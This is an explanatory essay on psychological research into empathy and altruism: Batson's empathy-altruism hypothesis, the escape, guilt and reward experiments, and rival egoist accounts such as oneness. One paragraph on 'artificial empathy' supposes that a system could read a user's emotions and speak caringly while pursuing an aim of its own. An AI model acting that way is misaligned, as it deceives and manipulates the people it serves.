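# Empathy, altruism and the limits of empathy as a guide to good conduct, in people and in AI

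## What researchers mean by empathy, concern and altruism

Empathy can mean working out what another person thinks or feels, coming to share the feeling, or feeling sorry for them. Social psychologists study it mainly because people who feel it tend to help. The American psychologist C. Daniel Batson has spent decades defending the empathy-altruism hypothesis, the idea that feeling for a person in need produces a wish to help for that person's sake rather than for the helper's own benefit. Some psychologists doubt that such a motive exists. Other critics accept that it does but think empathy is a poor guide to conduct, because it favours people who are near or similar to us and is easy to exploit. The debate also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers have proposed making systems safer by giving them something like empathy.

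Much of the disagreement about empathy comes from the word itself. Edward Titchener coined it in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, which the philosopher Theodor Lipps had used for the way an observer projects himself into an object to "see" it from the inside. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, recount how the meaning then changed. Clinicians in the 1950s meant an accurate and dispassionate grasp of a client's point of view. Around 1960 psychologists began to mean a feeling, and from the late 1970s some of them, including Batson, meant only the tender feelings that Adam Smith and David Hume had called sympathy or compassion. Batson (2011), in *These Things Called Empathy*, counts eight distinct states that are now called empathy. He thinks they get confused partly because researchers use empathy to answer two separate questions: how one person can know what another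 is thinking and feeling, and what leads a person to respond to suffering with care. A good answer to one question may not answer the other.

### One scene, six responses

Batson distinguishes the states using one scene, in which a friend cries over losing a job. The scene could also take place in an office. Maria comes back from a meeting with her manager, sits down and after a minute starts to cry. The company is cutting her job. She says she isn't angry, only hurt and a bit scared. David, at the next desk, has heard talk of more cuts.

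David's chest may tighten before he knows what has happened. This is *emotional contagion*, catching another person's mood, and it can happen without his noticing where the mood came from. It doesn't lead to any particular act, and he might simply be short with the next person who rings. In one of the most cited studies of contagion, Sagi and Hoffman (1976) played recordings to babies one or two days old, who cried more at another infant's cry than at a synthetic cry or at silence. Many psychologists took this for an inborn, rudimentary empathy. But Batson points out that the babies' next feed was an hour or more away, and that crying when a rival cries may be a bid for food. Chicks in a nest also start peeping together, and nobody credits them with empathy, so a shared reaction alone is weak evidence of it.

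If David feels hurt and scared because Maria does, and knows the feeling comes from her, he is experiencing *affective empathy*. Batson groups this with contagion, while other writers separate the two by whether the person knows the source of the feeling. David may go and sit with Maria because her trouble has become partly his. He may also get stuck in the fear. Batson gives the example of a passenger on a rough flight who picks up the nervousness around him, then dwells on his own and feels less for the others as a result.

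*Cognitive empathy* is working out what Maria thinks and feels, which David can do without sharing any of it or caring about it. He might realise that she hates crying in front of the whole floor and steer her into an empty meeting room, or he might see that she is in no state to argue and pick this moment to ask for her best client. Chess players and negotiators use the same skill against their opponents.

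*Personal distress* is David's own discomfort. Her crying upsets him and reminds him of his own job. He can end the discomfort by comforting her or by taking his laptop to another floor. Batson cites a study of mothers in which those at high risk of abusing a child more often reported distress at an infant's crying, while those at low risk reported more sympathy and compassion. This suggests that being strongly affected by someone's suffering doesn't guarantee treating them well.

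If David feels sorry *for* Maria, he has *empathic concern*, which is what Batson means when he writes just "empathy". Walking away would not satisfy him, because it would do nothing for her. He might ring a friend who is hiring, but he should be just as content if somebody else rings first, as long as it helps her.

*Compassion* overlaps heavily with empathic concern, and Batson lists it as one of the ingredients. The separate word is useful for warm concern and a wish to help that don't involve sharing the suffering. Goetz and colleagues make this distinction, treating compassion as a distinct emotional state and reserving "empathy" for the vicarious experience of another's emotions. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who criticizes empathy in the sense of sharing feelings, recommends compassion instead. A compassionate David could stay calm and spend an hour going through the severance papers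 with her.

Zaki (2016) defines empathy more broadly than researchers who separate its parts, as the ability and tendency to share and understand others' internal states. This definition is reasonable for studying how the parts work together, but it is less useful here because several of the arguments about empathy concern only one part.

### What concern has to match

Batson defines empathic concern as an other-oriented emotion elicited by the perceived welfare of someone in need and congruent with it. People misread "congruent," which refers only to the emotion's valence (whether it is positive or negative), not its content. If Maria is scared and David is sad for her, their emotions differ, but his is congruent because it and her situation are both negative.

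For Batson, empathic concern does not require the other person to feel anything. In a reply to the primatologist Frans de Waal, on the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, he gives the example of an unconscious accident victim, for whom a bystander can feel a great deal although the victim has no feeling to share. De Waal thinks that the other's situation resonates in us and becomes partly our own, and that the more sophisticated kinds of concern build on that resonance. Batson accepts that sharing a feeling, or imagining oneself in the other's place, can be a stepping stone to concern, but he calls it a slippery one because people get wrapped up in their own reaction and lose sight of the other person.

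The word "perceived" in the definition also matters, because David's concern depends on what he believes about Maria's welfare, and he may be wrong. If she secretly wanted to leave, his sorrow for her still counts as empathic concern, but his help may be of no use to her.

### Whose welfare is the goal?

Batson uses "altruism" to mean a motive, and the empathy-altruism hypothesis is the claim that the feeling of concern produces this motive. Batson and Shaw define altruism as a motivational state whose ultimate goal is to increase another's welfare, and egoism as one whose ultimate goal is to increase one's own. An *ultimate goal* is something a person wants as an end in itself, while an *instrumental goal* is wanted only as a means to something else.

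Suppose Maria is crying, and David makes her a cup of tea and stays with her. If his ultimate goal is for her to feel better, his motive is altruistic, and any pleasure he gets from helping is a by-product. If he wants the crying to stop because it unsettles him, or wants the office to think well of him, comforting her is a means to that end and his motive is egoistic. He does the same thing in either case, so watching people help cannot show which motive they have. Batson and Shaw compare a single act with two possible goals to one equation with two unknowns.

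They solve this by changing the situation so that a person can reach one goal without the other. In their example, Suzie is suddenly attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father mails her two concert tickets. Suzie walks past Frank and invites John, which shows Frank that she was after the concert. A person drops an instrumental goal once there is an easier way to get what she really wants, but she can't bypass an ultimate goal and still get what she wants. Batson's experiments on empathy apply the same reasoning to helping.

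Some consequences of these definitions run against ordinary speech:

- Altruism need not involve sacrifice. A hug that costs nothing can be altruistic, while a soldier who throws himself on a grenade may be escaping the guilt he expects to feel if he doesn't.
- Enjoying the result does not make a motive egoistic. People are usually pleased to get what they want, and Batson and Shaw point out that pleasure can follow from reaching a goal without having been the goal.
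- People can be mistaken about their own motives, so asking them is not enough.
- One person can have altruistic and egoistic motives at once, and a motive can also be neither. Someone who helps in order to uphold a principle of justice has no one's welfare as the ultimate goal.

An altruistic motive, as defined here, aims at the welfare of a particular person, so calling a motive "altruistic" doesn't praise it. David's motive can be altruistic even if he pursues Maria's welfare at the expense of someone else in the office.

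Miyazono and Inarimori (2021) observe in *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* that a defender of altruism can accept that most helping has selfish motives mixed into it, because the claim is only that people can be moved altruistically. An egoist who says that they cannot has a heavier burden of proof, because he or she has to find a purely selfish explanation for every apparent case of altruism.

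### How researchers measure empathy

The standard measure of empathic concern in experiments is a list of adjectives. After hearing about someone in trouble, participants rate how strongly they feel each emotion, typically from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). *Distress and empathy* (Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade, 1987) lists sympathetic, moved, compassionate, tender, warm and softhearted as the words for empathy, and alarmed, upset, worried, disturbed, distressed and troubled as the words for personal distress. Researchers average the ratings in each group to get a score, and the two scores are statistically distinguishable.

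These are self-reports, and people may misjudge their own feelings or want to look kind. The words are also ambiguous. "Distressed" counts towards personal distress on the list, but a participant may mean she feels distressed *for* the victim, which Batson's definition counts as concern. Nobody knows what a given score means, either. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants without any special instructions averaged 5.67 out of 7 for concern, while those trying to stay detached still averaged 5.07. Either detachment is very hard or people routinely give high ratings for sympathy.

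Many researchers measure empathy as a lasting trait with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire from Davis (1980). Respondents rate how well each of 28 statements describes them on a five-point scale. The statements form four sets of seven: perspective taking (how readily someone adopts another's point of view), fantasy (how readily they enter into the feelings of fictional characters), empathic concern, and personal distress in tense situations. Some researchers question whether the fantasy and personal distress items measure empathy at all.

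A bigger problem affects the cognitive side. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and compared what people reported about their skill at reading others with how they did on actual tests of it. The self-ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation in performance. Self-ratings of *affective* empathy predicted the test results about equally well, which is to say hardly at all. So a high score for perspective taking is evidence that someone thinks of himself as good at understanding people, and not much evidence that he is. (The result does not show that the concern items fail, because there is no comparable test with right answers for concern.)

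To study empathy without relying on self-report, researchers can scan a volunteer's brain while the volunteer watches another person in pain, and check whether regions that respond to the volunteer's own pain also respond then. The main weakness is that an overlap does not identify the emotion. The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two of the usual regions, are involved in responses to threat as well as to pain, so activity there might reflect shared suffering or alarm. Batson raises a similar objection to studies in which two people's bodily arousal rises and falls together. The observer may be feeling a different emotion, or may be reacting to the same situation rather than to the other person.

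There is some evidence for the alarm reading, though it comes from reaction times and not scanners. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Subliminal perception of others' physical pain induces personal distress*, flashed pictures of painful scenes for 18 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to notice them. Afterwards participants' attention went more to fearful faces than to sad ones, and in another experiment they were quicker to make avoiding responses. I would not lean on this heavily

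The first experiment had 25 students. Also, a reaction to a picture that nobody consciously saw may have little to do with what David feels after ten minutes with Maria. Still, a fast response to someone else's pain can be fear.

### How researchers induce it

To find out what concern causes, experimenters vary it, usually through instructions. For example, before participants hear a radio interview with a person who has had some misfortune, one group reads an instruction to "imagine how the person being interviewed feels" about what has happened, and another reads an instruction to "remain objective and detached". Psychologists call the first exercise *perspective-taking* and label the two groups "high empathy" and "low empathy".

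In 1997, Batson and two colleagues asked some participants to imagine how another person felt, some to imagine how they themselves would feel in the same situation, and some to stay detached. Both groups that imagined feelings felt more concern than the detached group. Those who imagined themselves in the situation also felt more personal distress, so that instruction is poorly suited to studying concern alone.

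The main weakness of the standard pair of instructions is that the difference in concern between them comes mostly from staying objective, which lowers concern. McAuliffe and colleagues found this by pooling 177 comparisons from 85 papers. Participants who imagined the other's feelings reported more concern than those who stayed objective, by 0.68 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely individual scores spread). Some experiments also had a group without perspective-taking instructions. Compared with that group, staying objective lowered concern by 0.45 standard deviations, while imagining the other's feelings raised it by only 0.08, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

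So the "high empathy" group is responding roughly as people normally would, while the "low empathy" group is holding back. Batson's comparisons are still valid, since the groups do differ in concern. But they compare ordinary concern with suppressed concern, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if people felt more than they usually do. McAuliffe and colleagues also found that more of the imagine-versus-objective studies had significant results than their statistical power would predict, which suggests that some nonsignificant results may have gone unpublished and that 0.68 may be too high.

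### Three disputes

The oldest dispute is about whether people can act for anyone's interest but their own. Philosophers have worried since Socrates that they may not be able to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. Batson thinks empathic concern is the counterexample. His opponents reply that the helper is relieving his own distress, or seeking a reward, or has come to see himself in the other person, so "another's welfare" no longer quite describes his goal.

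An altruistic motive does not settle whether empathy is a good guide to conduct. David's concern for Maria might be genuine and still lead him to neglect three people on another floor who lost their jobs the same day and whom he has never met. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025), a handbook chapter, covers evidence that catching another's pain often leads people to help, but that group membership and intimacy affect whose pain they catch. Defenders of empathy think that people can correct for such biases and would care less about everyone without empathy.

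The third dispute is whether giving a machine empathy would make it safer. "Artificial empathy" can mean that a system recognises a user's emotions, that it writes in a caring tone, or that the states of others affect what it does in some deeper way. A machine can have some of these without the others, just as David could read Maria perfectly and say all the right things while trying to win her client.

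## The case that empathic concern produces altruism

The theory that people only ever act for their own benefit is simpler, as Batson and Shaw admit, because it has one kind of ultimate goal instead of two. But it is wrong if concern for someone makes even some people, some of the time, want that person's welfare for its own sake.

### From seeing a need to wanting to meet it

On Batson and Shaw's account, David feels concern for Maria only if he notices that she is in need and imagines how the situation affects her. Paying attention to her isn't enough, because he could study her coldly. Adam Smith described this act of imagination in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He wrote that a man who condoles with a bereaved father considers what he would suffer if he really were that father, rather than what he would suffer if he lost a son of his own.

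After that, the strength of David's concern depends on how bad Maria's trouble is and how attached he is to her. Attachment also makes him more likely to take her perspective in the first place. Batson and Shaw's model case is a parent's attachment to a child. They think people also become attached to friends and pets, and more weakly to strangers who seem similar to themselves. They admit that they cannot define attachment and offer only clues to it, such as heartache at parting and joy at reunion. This gap matters because attachment considerably affects who gets help.

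Batson's next claim is disputed. He thinks David's concern produces a motive that aims at ending Maria's suffering, and that this motive grows stronger as the concern does. Concern for someone who is suffering is usually unpleasant, as Batson accepts, so David has a selfish reason to help her, which is to stop feeling bad. Selfish motives will usually be there too, because the scene that arouses David's concern can also upset him and make him wonder what people will think if he does nothing. When all these motives favour helping, they add up.

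Even with an altruistic motive, David will look for the easiest way of getting Maria what she needs. Batson and Shaw call this wish to save effort egoistic, but they think it exists alongside the altruistic motive without changing it. A parent who buys the cheaper of two equally good medicines still wants the child to get well. If every way of helping demands too much of David, he will do nothing and the motive will fade. He may also get rid of the motive by telling himself that Maria will be fine, or that she brought her trouble on herself. *The Effects of Personal Norms and Responsibility Denial on Volunteering to Help* (Oster, 1991) reports that in Batson's laboratory work, even participants who felt a lot of empathy walked away when helping became very demanding.

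Allowing for the burden of helping is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can blame any refusal to help on that burden. A fair test has to hold the burden fixed and change something else.

### Making it easy to leave

Batson and his colleagues gave their participants an easy way to reach a selfish goal without helping anyone, much as Suzie's father gave her another way to get to the concert when he sent the tickets. A person who was only after the selfish goal should take the easy way.

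The case for altruism is an argument by elimination, though, so it can rule out only the selfish goals that experimenters have thought of. The alternative that psychologists had proposed most often was distress relief, the idea that people help in order to stop the unpleasant feeling of seeing someone suffer.

But David could also make it stop by going to work on another floor, which would do nothing for Maria. Leaving therefore separates the two motives. (Having somebody else help her doesn't, because that would satisfy both.) Batson and his colleagues varied how easily participants could leave, and compared people who felt a lot of concern with people who felt little. This gives four groups, or cells, and a prediction for each:

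| | Leaving is difficult | Leaving is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Little concern** | Both theories: much helping | Both theories: little helping |
| **Much concern** | Both theories: much helping | Distress relief: little helping. Altruism: much helping |

Both theories predict that many people who feel little concern will help if they cannot easily get away, because otherwise they will go on seeing the suffering. Both also predict that fewer of these people will help when leaving is easy, because they are mostly dealing with their own discomfort and can end it with less effort by leaving. People who feel a lot of concern and cannot easily get away should help on either theory, whether for the victim's sake or their own.

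The theories disagree only about people who feel a lot of concern and can easily leave. If concern is just another unpleasant feeling they want to get rid of, they should leave, perhaps even more readily than people who feel less concern, since they have more discomfort to escape. If concern makes them want the other person to be better off, they should stay and help, because leaving would not achieve that. The altruism hypothesis therefore predicts little helping when concern is low and leaving is easy, and much helping in the other three conditions.

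The experiment depends on the group that feels little concern and can easily escape. If nearly everyone in that group helped, the chance to leave evidently tempted hardly anyone, and we would learn very little from a high rate of helping among the concerned. Their continued helping when escape is easy is informative only if easy escape reduces helping among people who feel little concern.

Even a perfect result would not rule out every selfish motive for helping. People who leave earn no praise and may still feel guilty, so Batson needed other experiments to test whether people help to gain praise or avoid guilt.

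### Elaine and Carol

Batson and four colleagues used this design in two experiments in 1981, in which students watched a woman they knew as Elaine receive electric shocks. In the usual procedure, as Batson and Shaw describe it, participants believe they are watching a worker react badly to a series of uncomfortable shocks, and then get the chance to take the shocks in the worker's place. The experimenter also tells them what will happen if they don't help. In the difficult-escape condition they will keep watching, and in the easy-escape condition they will see no more.

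Participants who felt a lot of concern volunteered at a high rate to take the other person's shocks, whether or not they could leave. Taking shocks is a demanding way to help, and a strange way to relieve your own discomfort if you could simply stop watching. Easy escape reduced helping only among those who felt more distress than concern. By 1991, Batson and Shaw could cite more than half a dozen experiments with this design, and they reported the same pattern in all of them.

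One of these, by Toi and Batson (1982), had a different victim and a different means of escape from the Elaine study, though popular accounts sometimes confuse the two. As Oster describes it, participants listened to a recording of a suffering student, Carol, who needed help. Half were told to imagine what she was going through and half to attend to the facts. They filled in a checklist of 28 emotions and then had a chance to help her. Participants in the difficult-escape condition believed that Carol would be in their small psychology discussion group every week, while those in the easy-escape condition did not expect to meet her again. Helping was comparatively low only among students who had listened for the facts and did not expect to see her.

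The Carol study makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to watching electric shocks. Its difficult-escape condition added social pressure as well as more exposure to Carol. Sitting in a small class every week with someone you refused to help is embarrassing, and Oster counts shame and guilt among the drawbacks of leaving. This pressure matters less than it might seem, because the crucial group is the concerned students who could leave easily, and they still helped without facing it.

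Oster wanted to know whether something other than emotion could produce the same pattern. He ran two studies, partly with materials that Batson had shared. In the first, the instructions to imagine or observe did not produce significantly different levels of concern. Participants did feel more concern and distress after hearing a suffering student than after hearing a student talk about a hobby, so the recording itself had an effect.

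In the second study, Oster measured participants' *personal norms*, their sense of being morally obliged to help, instead of trying to induce an emotion. He then varied how easily they could escape. Those with strong norms kept helping when escape was easy, while those with weak norms did not. This is the same pattern Batson found, but with people grouped by their sense of duty instead of their concern.

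This is a problem for Batson's argument, because staying to help is then not distinctive of empathic concern. A person who acts from duty may want to uphold a principle, or may only want to keep thinking well of himself. Batson's instructions might have made people feel obliged to help. Oster's first study gives some reason to doubt this, since the instructions did not significantly change personal norms. But they didn't significantly change concern either, so the study is weak evidence.

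What the escape experiments do show, I think convincingly, is

 that people who feel concern are not helping merely to get away from an unpleasant sight. They would have left. To get from there to altruism, Batson has to eliminate the other selfish goals as well.

### Later experiments with money at stake

Economists often study generosity with the *dictator game*, in which one player divides a sum of money between himself and a recipient who has to accept the split. Across hundreds of studies, players give away about 30% on average. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (Klimecki, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) tested whether empathy would raise this figure. The 50 participants first played an ordinary round with an anonymous recipient. They then watched 44 short documentary videos. Half showed people suffering, such as a helpless child in an orphanage, and half showed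 people doing everyday things. After each video, participants decided how much of a new sum to give to the people in it.

Participants gave 71% of the money after the videos of suffering, 43% in the ordinary game and 31% after the everyday videos. Most people consider an even split fair, so the 71% suggests that something other than ordinary fairness motivated them.

The difference in giving between the videos is not enough to show that empathy caused it, because somebody who felt nothing might still give more to a child in an orphanage than to two people having a chat, who need the money less. The differences between participants are more informative. Those whose empathy rose most from the everyday videos to the suffering ones also increased their giving most, and the rise in empathy accounted for about 41% of the variation in the rise in giving. Negative emotion also predicted giving, but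 not once the researchers took empathy into account. This fits Batson's view that feeling concern and being upset have different effects.

The measure was crude, though. After making all their decisions, participants watched the videos again and answered a single question, "How much empathy did you feel?" Some may have remembered being generous and concluded that they had felt a lot. They also had to decide for themselves what "empathy" meant, and one question cannot separate feeling *for* someone from feeling *as* they do, a distinction that In-Mind's *Altruism* draws.

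Klimecki and colleagues also define altruism differently from Batson, as a costly act for another's benefit, whatever the ultimate goal. Someone who gave 71% to feel better about the orphan would count as altruistic under their definition but not under Batson's. Their experiment did not vary how easily participants could escape. It is good evidence that empathy goes with costly giving, but it doesn't show whose welfare the givers ultimately wanted to improve.

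FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2015) came closer to the question of motive in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* by measuring concern and distress separately. Participants lay in a brain scanner and started with £20. On each of 20 trials they could keep up to £1 of it, but the more they kept, the stronger the shock to another person, whom they had met beforehand. They then watched that person's reaction on video and rated their own distress. The other person was working with the researchers, who had recorded the reactions in advance. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the money participants had kept into as much as £200.

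Most people were not very generous. They kept £12.71 on average, and only one of the 17 participants in the analysis chose more than once to give no shock. But those who scored higher on the empathic concern scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index gave up more money, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation for the personal distress scale was only 0.16, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

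This is the result Batson would expect, but it comes from only 17 people. With so few, a correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true value anywhere from just above zero to about 0.8, and the gap between 0.53 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance. The word "drives" in the title is too strong, because the researchers measured concern as a lasting trait and did not manipulate it. In the dictator-game study, scores on the same questionnaire did not predict giving.

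Distress was also linked to helping. When participants reported more distress after one trial, they tended to choose a weaker shock on the next. An egoist would expect this, since paying for a milder shock also makes the video less upsetting to watch. Participants could leave without losing their hourly pay, but the chance of winning up to £200 gave them a reason to stay, so this was not a clean test of escape. FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that costly helping probably depends on more than one emotional state.

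The brain scans are consistent with both egoistic and altruistic explanations. When people high in concern watched the results of their more generous choices, they showed more activity in the ventral tegmental area, the caudate and the subgenual anterior cingulate. The researchers connect these regions with attachment and caring for others, but some of these regions also respond to reward, including the "warm glow" people get from giving. An egoist can take this as a sign that generous people gave to get the glow. Batson can reply that the glow was a by-product and that these people wanted someone else to be spared pain.

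### What Batson does not claim

Batson bases his confidence on the whole series of experiments, including those on praise and guilt. Writing for the National Humanities Center in 2009, he called the support for his hypothesis "quite strong" and concluded that altruistic motivation seems to be "within the human repertoire". This conclusion leaves open how much everyday helping comes from habit, duty or the hope of a favour in return.

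He also does not claim that concern is the only source of altruism. A comment on his essay, published by the National Humanities Center (2009), says that other sources are possible and worth exploring, though the evidence for them is less clear. If David helped Maria for her own sake without feeling concern for her, that would not refute the hypothesis.

Batson also does not think that altruism is the same as morality. Batson and Shaw take the word from the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who coined it in the nineteenth century, but they drop what they call his "utopian moralizing". In later experiments, Batson found that people who felt concern for one person sometimes favoured that person unfairly over others.

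## Rival explanations of why empathy leads to helping

The escape experiments count against only one selfish motive. David might still help Maria because he would feel guilty otherwise, hopes for thanks, or has come to see her as partly himself.

Any such explanation also has to account for why people help more when they feel more concern. Ordinary guilt can't explain this, because most of us expect some guilt if we refuse to help, whatever we feel. So Batson's opponents had to claim that concern itself adds a further incentive to help. For example, we may have learned as children that it is worse to refuse someone we feel sorry for.

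### Leaving without forgetting

The escape experiments rested on the assumption that participants who left would stop feeling bad. But David could take his laptop to another floor and still spend the afternoon thinking about Maria. If concerned participants expected to keep picturing the victim, leaving was not an easy escape for them, and helping was the only way to get relief.

Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this in *Altruism or psychological escape*. They told some participants that a memory technique would erase what they had just heard about a person in need, and others that the technique would make them remember it. Someone who only wants relief has little reason to help if she expects to forget soon. Concerned participants helped even when they expected to forget, and Miyazono and Inarimori count this against the memory objection. But the result depends on participants believing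 a rather odd claim about the technique. Those who doubted it would have expected to remember, so both theories predict that they would help.

### Guilt and other people's opinions

Bernard Mandeville argued in the early eighteenth century that there is no merit in saving a baby who is about to fall into a fire, because we do it to spare ourselves the pain of watching it fall. The modern version is that people who feel concern for someone help in order to avoid blame from others or from themselves.

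In 1986, Fultz, Batson and three colleagues tested whether people who feel empathy help in order to avoid blame from others. Their participants, all women students, could offer to help a lonely young woman. Some believed that she and the experimenter would both know if they refused. The rest heard about her loneliness from one source and got the chance to help from another, apparently unrelated source, so they thought nobody would know if they refused. Batson and Shaw report that in both of the team's studies, women who felt more concern helped more even when they thought a refusal would stay secret.

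Nobody can keep a refusal secret from herself, so guilt is harder to test. Batson and his colleagues reasoned that most people let themselves off if they have a decent excuse. Three of the five studies they published in 1988 therefore gave some participants an excuse for not helping:

- Participants deciding whether to give time to a young woman saw how seven other students had answered. Either five had agreed to help her or only two had.
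- Participants could work on a task that earned them raffle tickets for a $30 prize, or on one that reduced the number of shocks another student would get. Some learned that one task used numbers and the other letters, and that most people preferred whichever earned the tickets. They could tell themselves that they just liked numbers.
- Participants could take another student's shocks only if they passed a qualifying test. Some heard that most students pass it and others that most fail.

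Participants who felt little concern helped less when they had an excuse not to, but those who felt a lot of concern helped anyway. The qualifying test also showed how hard people were trying. Someone who only wants a clear conscience can volunteer and then do badly, since nobody will blame her for failing a test that most people fail. Participants low in concern performed worse when the standard was high, while those high in concern performed better.

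These studies make guilt a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. The excuses worked on people who felt little concern, and concerned people may judge themselves more strictly. If David thinks that five other people's indifference is no reason to ignore a crying colleague, he would still feel guilty for doing so, and he may help to avoid that guilt. Egoism can explain the test scores in the same way, because a person who will feel guilty unless she did all she could has to try harder when the test is harder. To rule out guilt, Batson would need an excuse that concerned people accept, and it isn't clear that one exists.

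### Praise and pride

Concern might also make helping more rewarding. We may have learned to expect special credit, from others or from ourselves, for helping someone we feel sorry for.

Only the helper gets the credit, though, so if David is after it, he should be disappointed to find that somebody else has already got Maria a new job. In another of the 1988 studies, participants expected to be able to save a person from electric shocks without sacrificing anything themselves. Half then lost the chance to help. Some participants in each half learned that the person had been spared the shocks without their help. Concerned participants' moods improved more when the person escaped the shocks than when she did not, even if they had lost the chance to rescue her. Participants low in concern showed no reliable pattern.

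The remaining study used the Stroop task to examine what people were thinking about while they decided whether to help. In this task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word relates to something already on their minds. Participants heard about a young woman whose parents had died in a car accident and who was struggling to avoid putting her younger brother and sister up for adoption. They then named colours while deciding whether to help her. Some words concerned rewards ("proud", "praise"), some punishments ("guilt", "shame") and some her situation ("loss", "adopt"). Among participants who felt a lot of concern, helping was associated with slower responses only for the words about her situation.

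This fits altruism, but people don't always think about their goal while pursuing it. A salesman whose goal is a commission may think only about the customer's kitchen. The mood study is better evidence because it distinguished between the victim getting relief and the helper getting credit for it.

### Sharing in the relief

An egoist can accept the mood result and say that concerned people want the pleasure of seeing someone else's relief. Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed this in 1989 and called the pleasure *empathic joy*. David would feel this joy no matter who helped Maria, so the studies of praise and guilt do not count against this explanation, as Batson and Shaw acknowledge.

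People who help in order to enjoy another person's relief need to find out whether their help worked. Smith, Keating and Stotland told some participants that they would hear how their help had worked out, and others that they would not. If people help for the joy, concern should make no difference to helping among those who expect no news. Concern went with more helping in both groups, as Batson would predict. However, the experiment failed a check on whether it had changed what it was supposed to change, so the researchers set this result aside. They regrouped participants by subtracting each person's reported distress from their reported empathy, and this analysis favored the joy theory. Batson and Shaw doubt that the subtraction is valid here, but they have little confidence in the original result either.

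Batson and five colleagues followed up with three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). One again varied whether participants would hear how the person they helped was doing, and concerned participants helped either way. The other two gave participants no chance to help. Instead, they chose whether to hear a second interview with the person in need or an interview with somebody else. Supposed experts had told them that the chance of a substantial improvement by the second interview was 20%, 50% or 80%. If concerned participants wanted the joy of hearing that the person had improved, they should have chosen her more often when improvement was more likely. They chose her more often than the other participants did, but their choices did not follow the odds.

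People who feel concern therefore do not seem to want only good news. They might still want to end their own uncertainty about how she is, which would be a selfish reason to hear the interview however likely good news was. Choosing to hear an interview is also quite different from helping her.

### Cheering oneself up

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, suggested instead that concern for someone who is suffering comes with sadness, and that people help to feel better. Most adults have learned that doing a good deed lifts their mood. On this view, called *negative-state relief*, David could lose interest in helping Maria if he got some good news of his own.

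Cialdini and his colleagues reported results like this in 1987. In one experiment, some participants received money or praise before they had a chance to help. In another, some believed a pill had temporarily frozen their mood, so helping could not improve it. Concern did less to increase helping in both cases. Batson and Shaw object that these procedures also distracted participants. If somebody hands David a prize while Maria is talking, he may help her less simply because he has stopped thinking about her.

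A cleaner test is to tell people in advance that something will cheer them up whether or not they help. Schaller and Cialdini did this in 1988 and claimed support for negative-state relief, though they admitted the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered favored that explanation, but the result was statistically reliable only in an uncorrected analysis that adjusted for the time of semester. The proportion of people who helped fit altruism at least as well. Batson and his colleagues ran two similar experiments in 1989, one with shocks and one with the orphaned family, and concerned participants still helped when they expected to be cheered up anyway. Batson and Shaw conclude that negative-state relief is probably wrong, but acknowledge that they could be mistaken.

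### When the other person is part of you

By 1997 Cialdini thought that Batson had won most of these arguments. But in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues object that Batson removed selfish motives only one at a time, guilt in one experiment and sadness in another. People may have helped out of sadness in the first and guilt in the second, in which case both experiments would seem to support altruism although nobody was altruistic. This is possible, but a different selfish motive would have to cause the helping in each experiment, and mainly among the people who felt concern.

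Their own explanation is *oneness*, also known as self-other merging. They think that being close to someone, or imagining that person's situation, makes people see more of themselves in the other. The merging affects how people think of themselves, but they still know whose body is whose.

Oneness challenges Batson's hypothesis differently from guilt or sadness, because his definitions of altruism and egoism both assume that helpers distinguish themselves from the person they help. If David sees Maria as part of himself, helping her is partly helping himself, and there is no clear answer to whose welfare he is after. Cialdini and colleagues therefore call such help "nonaltruistic" instead of selfish. Batson accepts that his hypothesis requires the two people to be distinct, but he doubts that people ever really merge.

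Cialdini and colleagues also argue from evolution, but less convincingly. Relatives share genes, so natural selection can favour helping them, and Cialdini and colleagues infer that valuing a relative's welfare should not be called selfless. But explaining how parents came to care about their children does not settle what the parents want. A father at a hospital bed can want his daughter to live for her own sake, even if natural selection is the reason he has that wish.

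The main evidence is three questionnaire studies. In the first, 90 students described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. They then imagined that this person's landlord had just evicted them, and chose how much they would do about it. The options ran from doing nothing, or handing over an apartment guide, up to letting the person live with them rent-free. To measure oneness, the researchers showed seven pairs of circles that overlapped more and more, and asked which pair best described the relationship. They also asked how far the student would use the word "we" for the two of them. These were the averages:

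| | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Close relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help offered (0 to 8.3, weighted by cost) | 1.20 | 4.13 | 6.63 | 6.89 |
| Empathic concern (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Oneness (1 to 7) | 1.52 | 3.16 | 4.52 | 4.57 |

Concern rises from strangers to acquaintances and then hardly changes, while oneness and helping both keep rising as far as friends. As this pattern suggests, oneness predicted helping better, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.45 for concern.

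Cialdini and colleagues then found that among people who felt the same degree of oneness, concern did not predict helping to a statistically significant degree. Oneness on its own accounted for 30% of the variation in helping, and concern on its own for less than half a percent. Their second study, with 74 students, replaced the eviction with a death that left two children without a home, and the third, with 263, added someone who needed to make a phone call. In both, oneness again predicted helping, and concern did not once oneness was taken into account. This was true even among students who had described near strangers, who are most like the victims in Batson's experiments.

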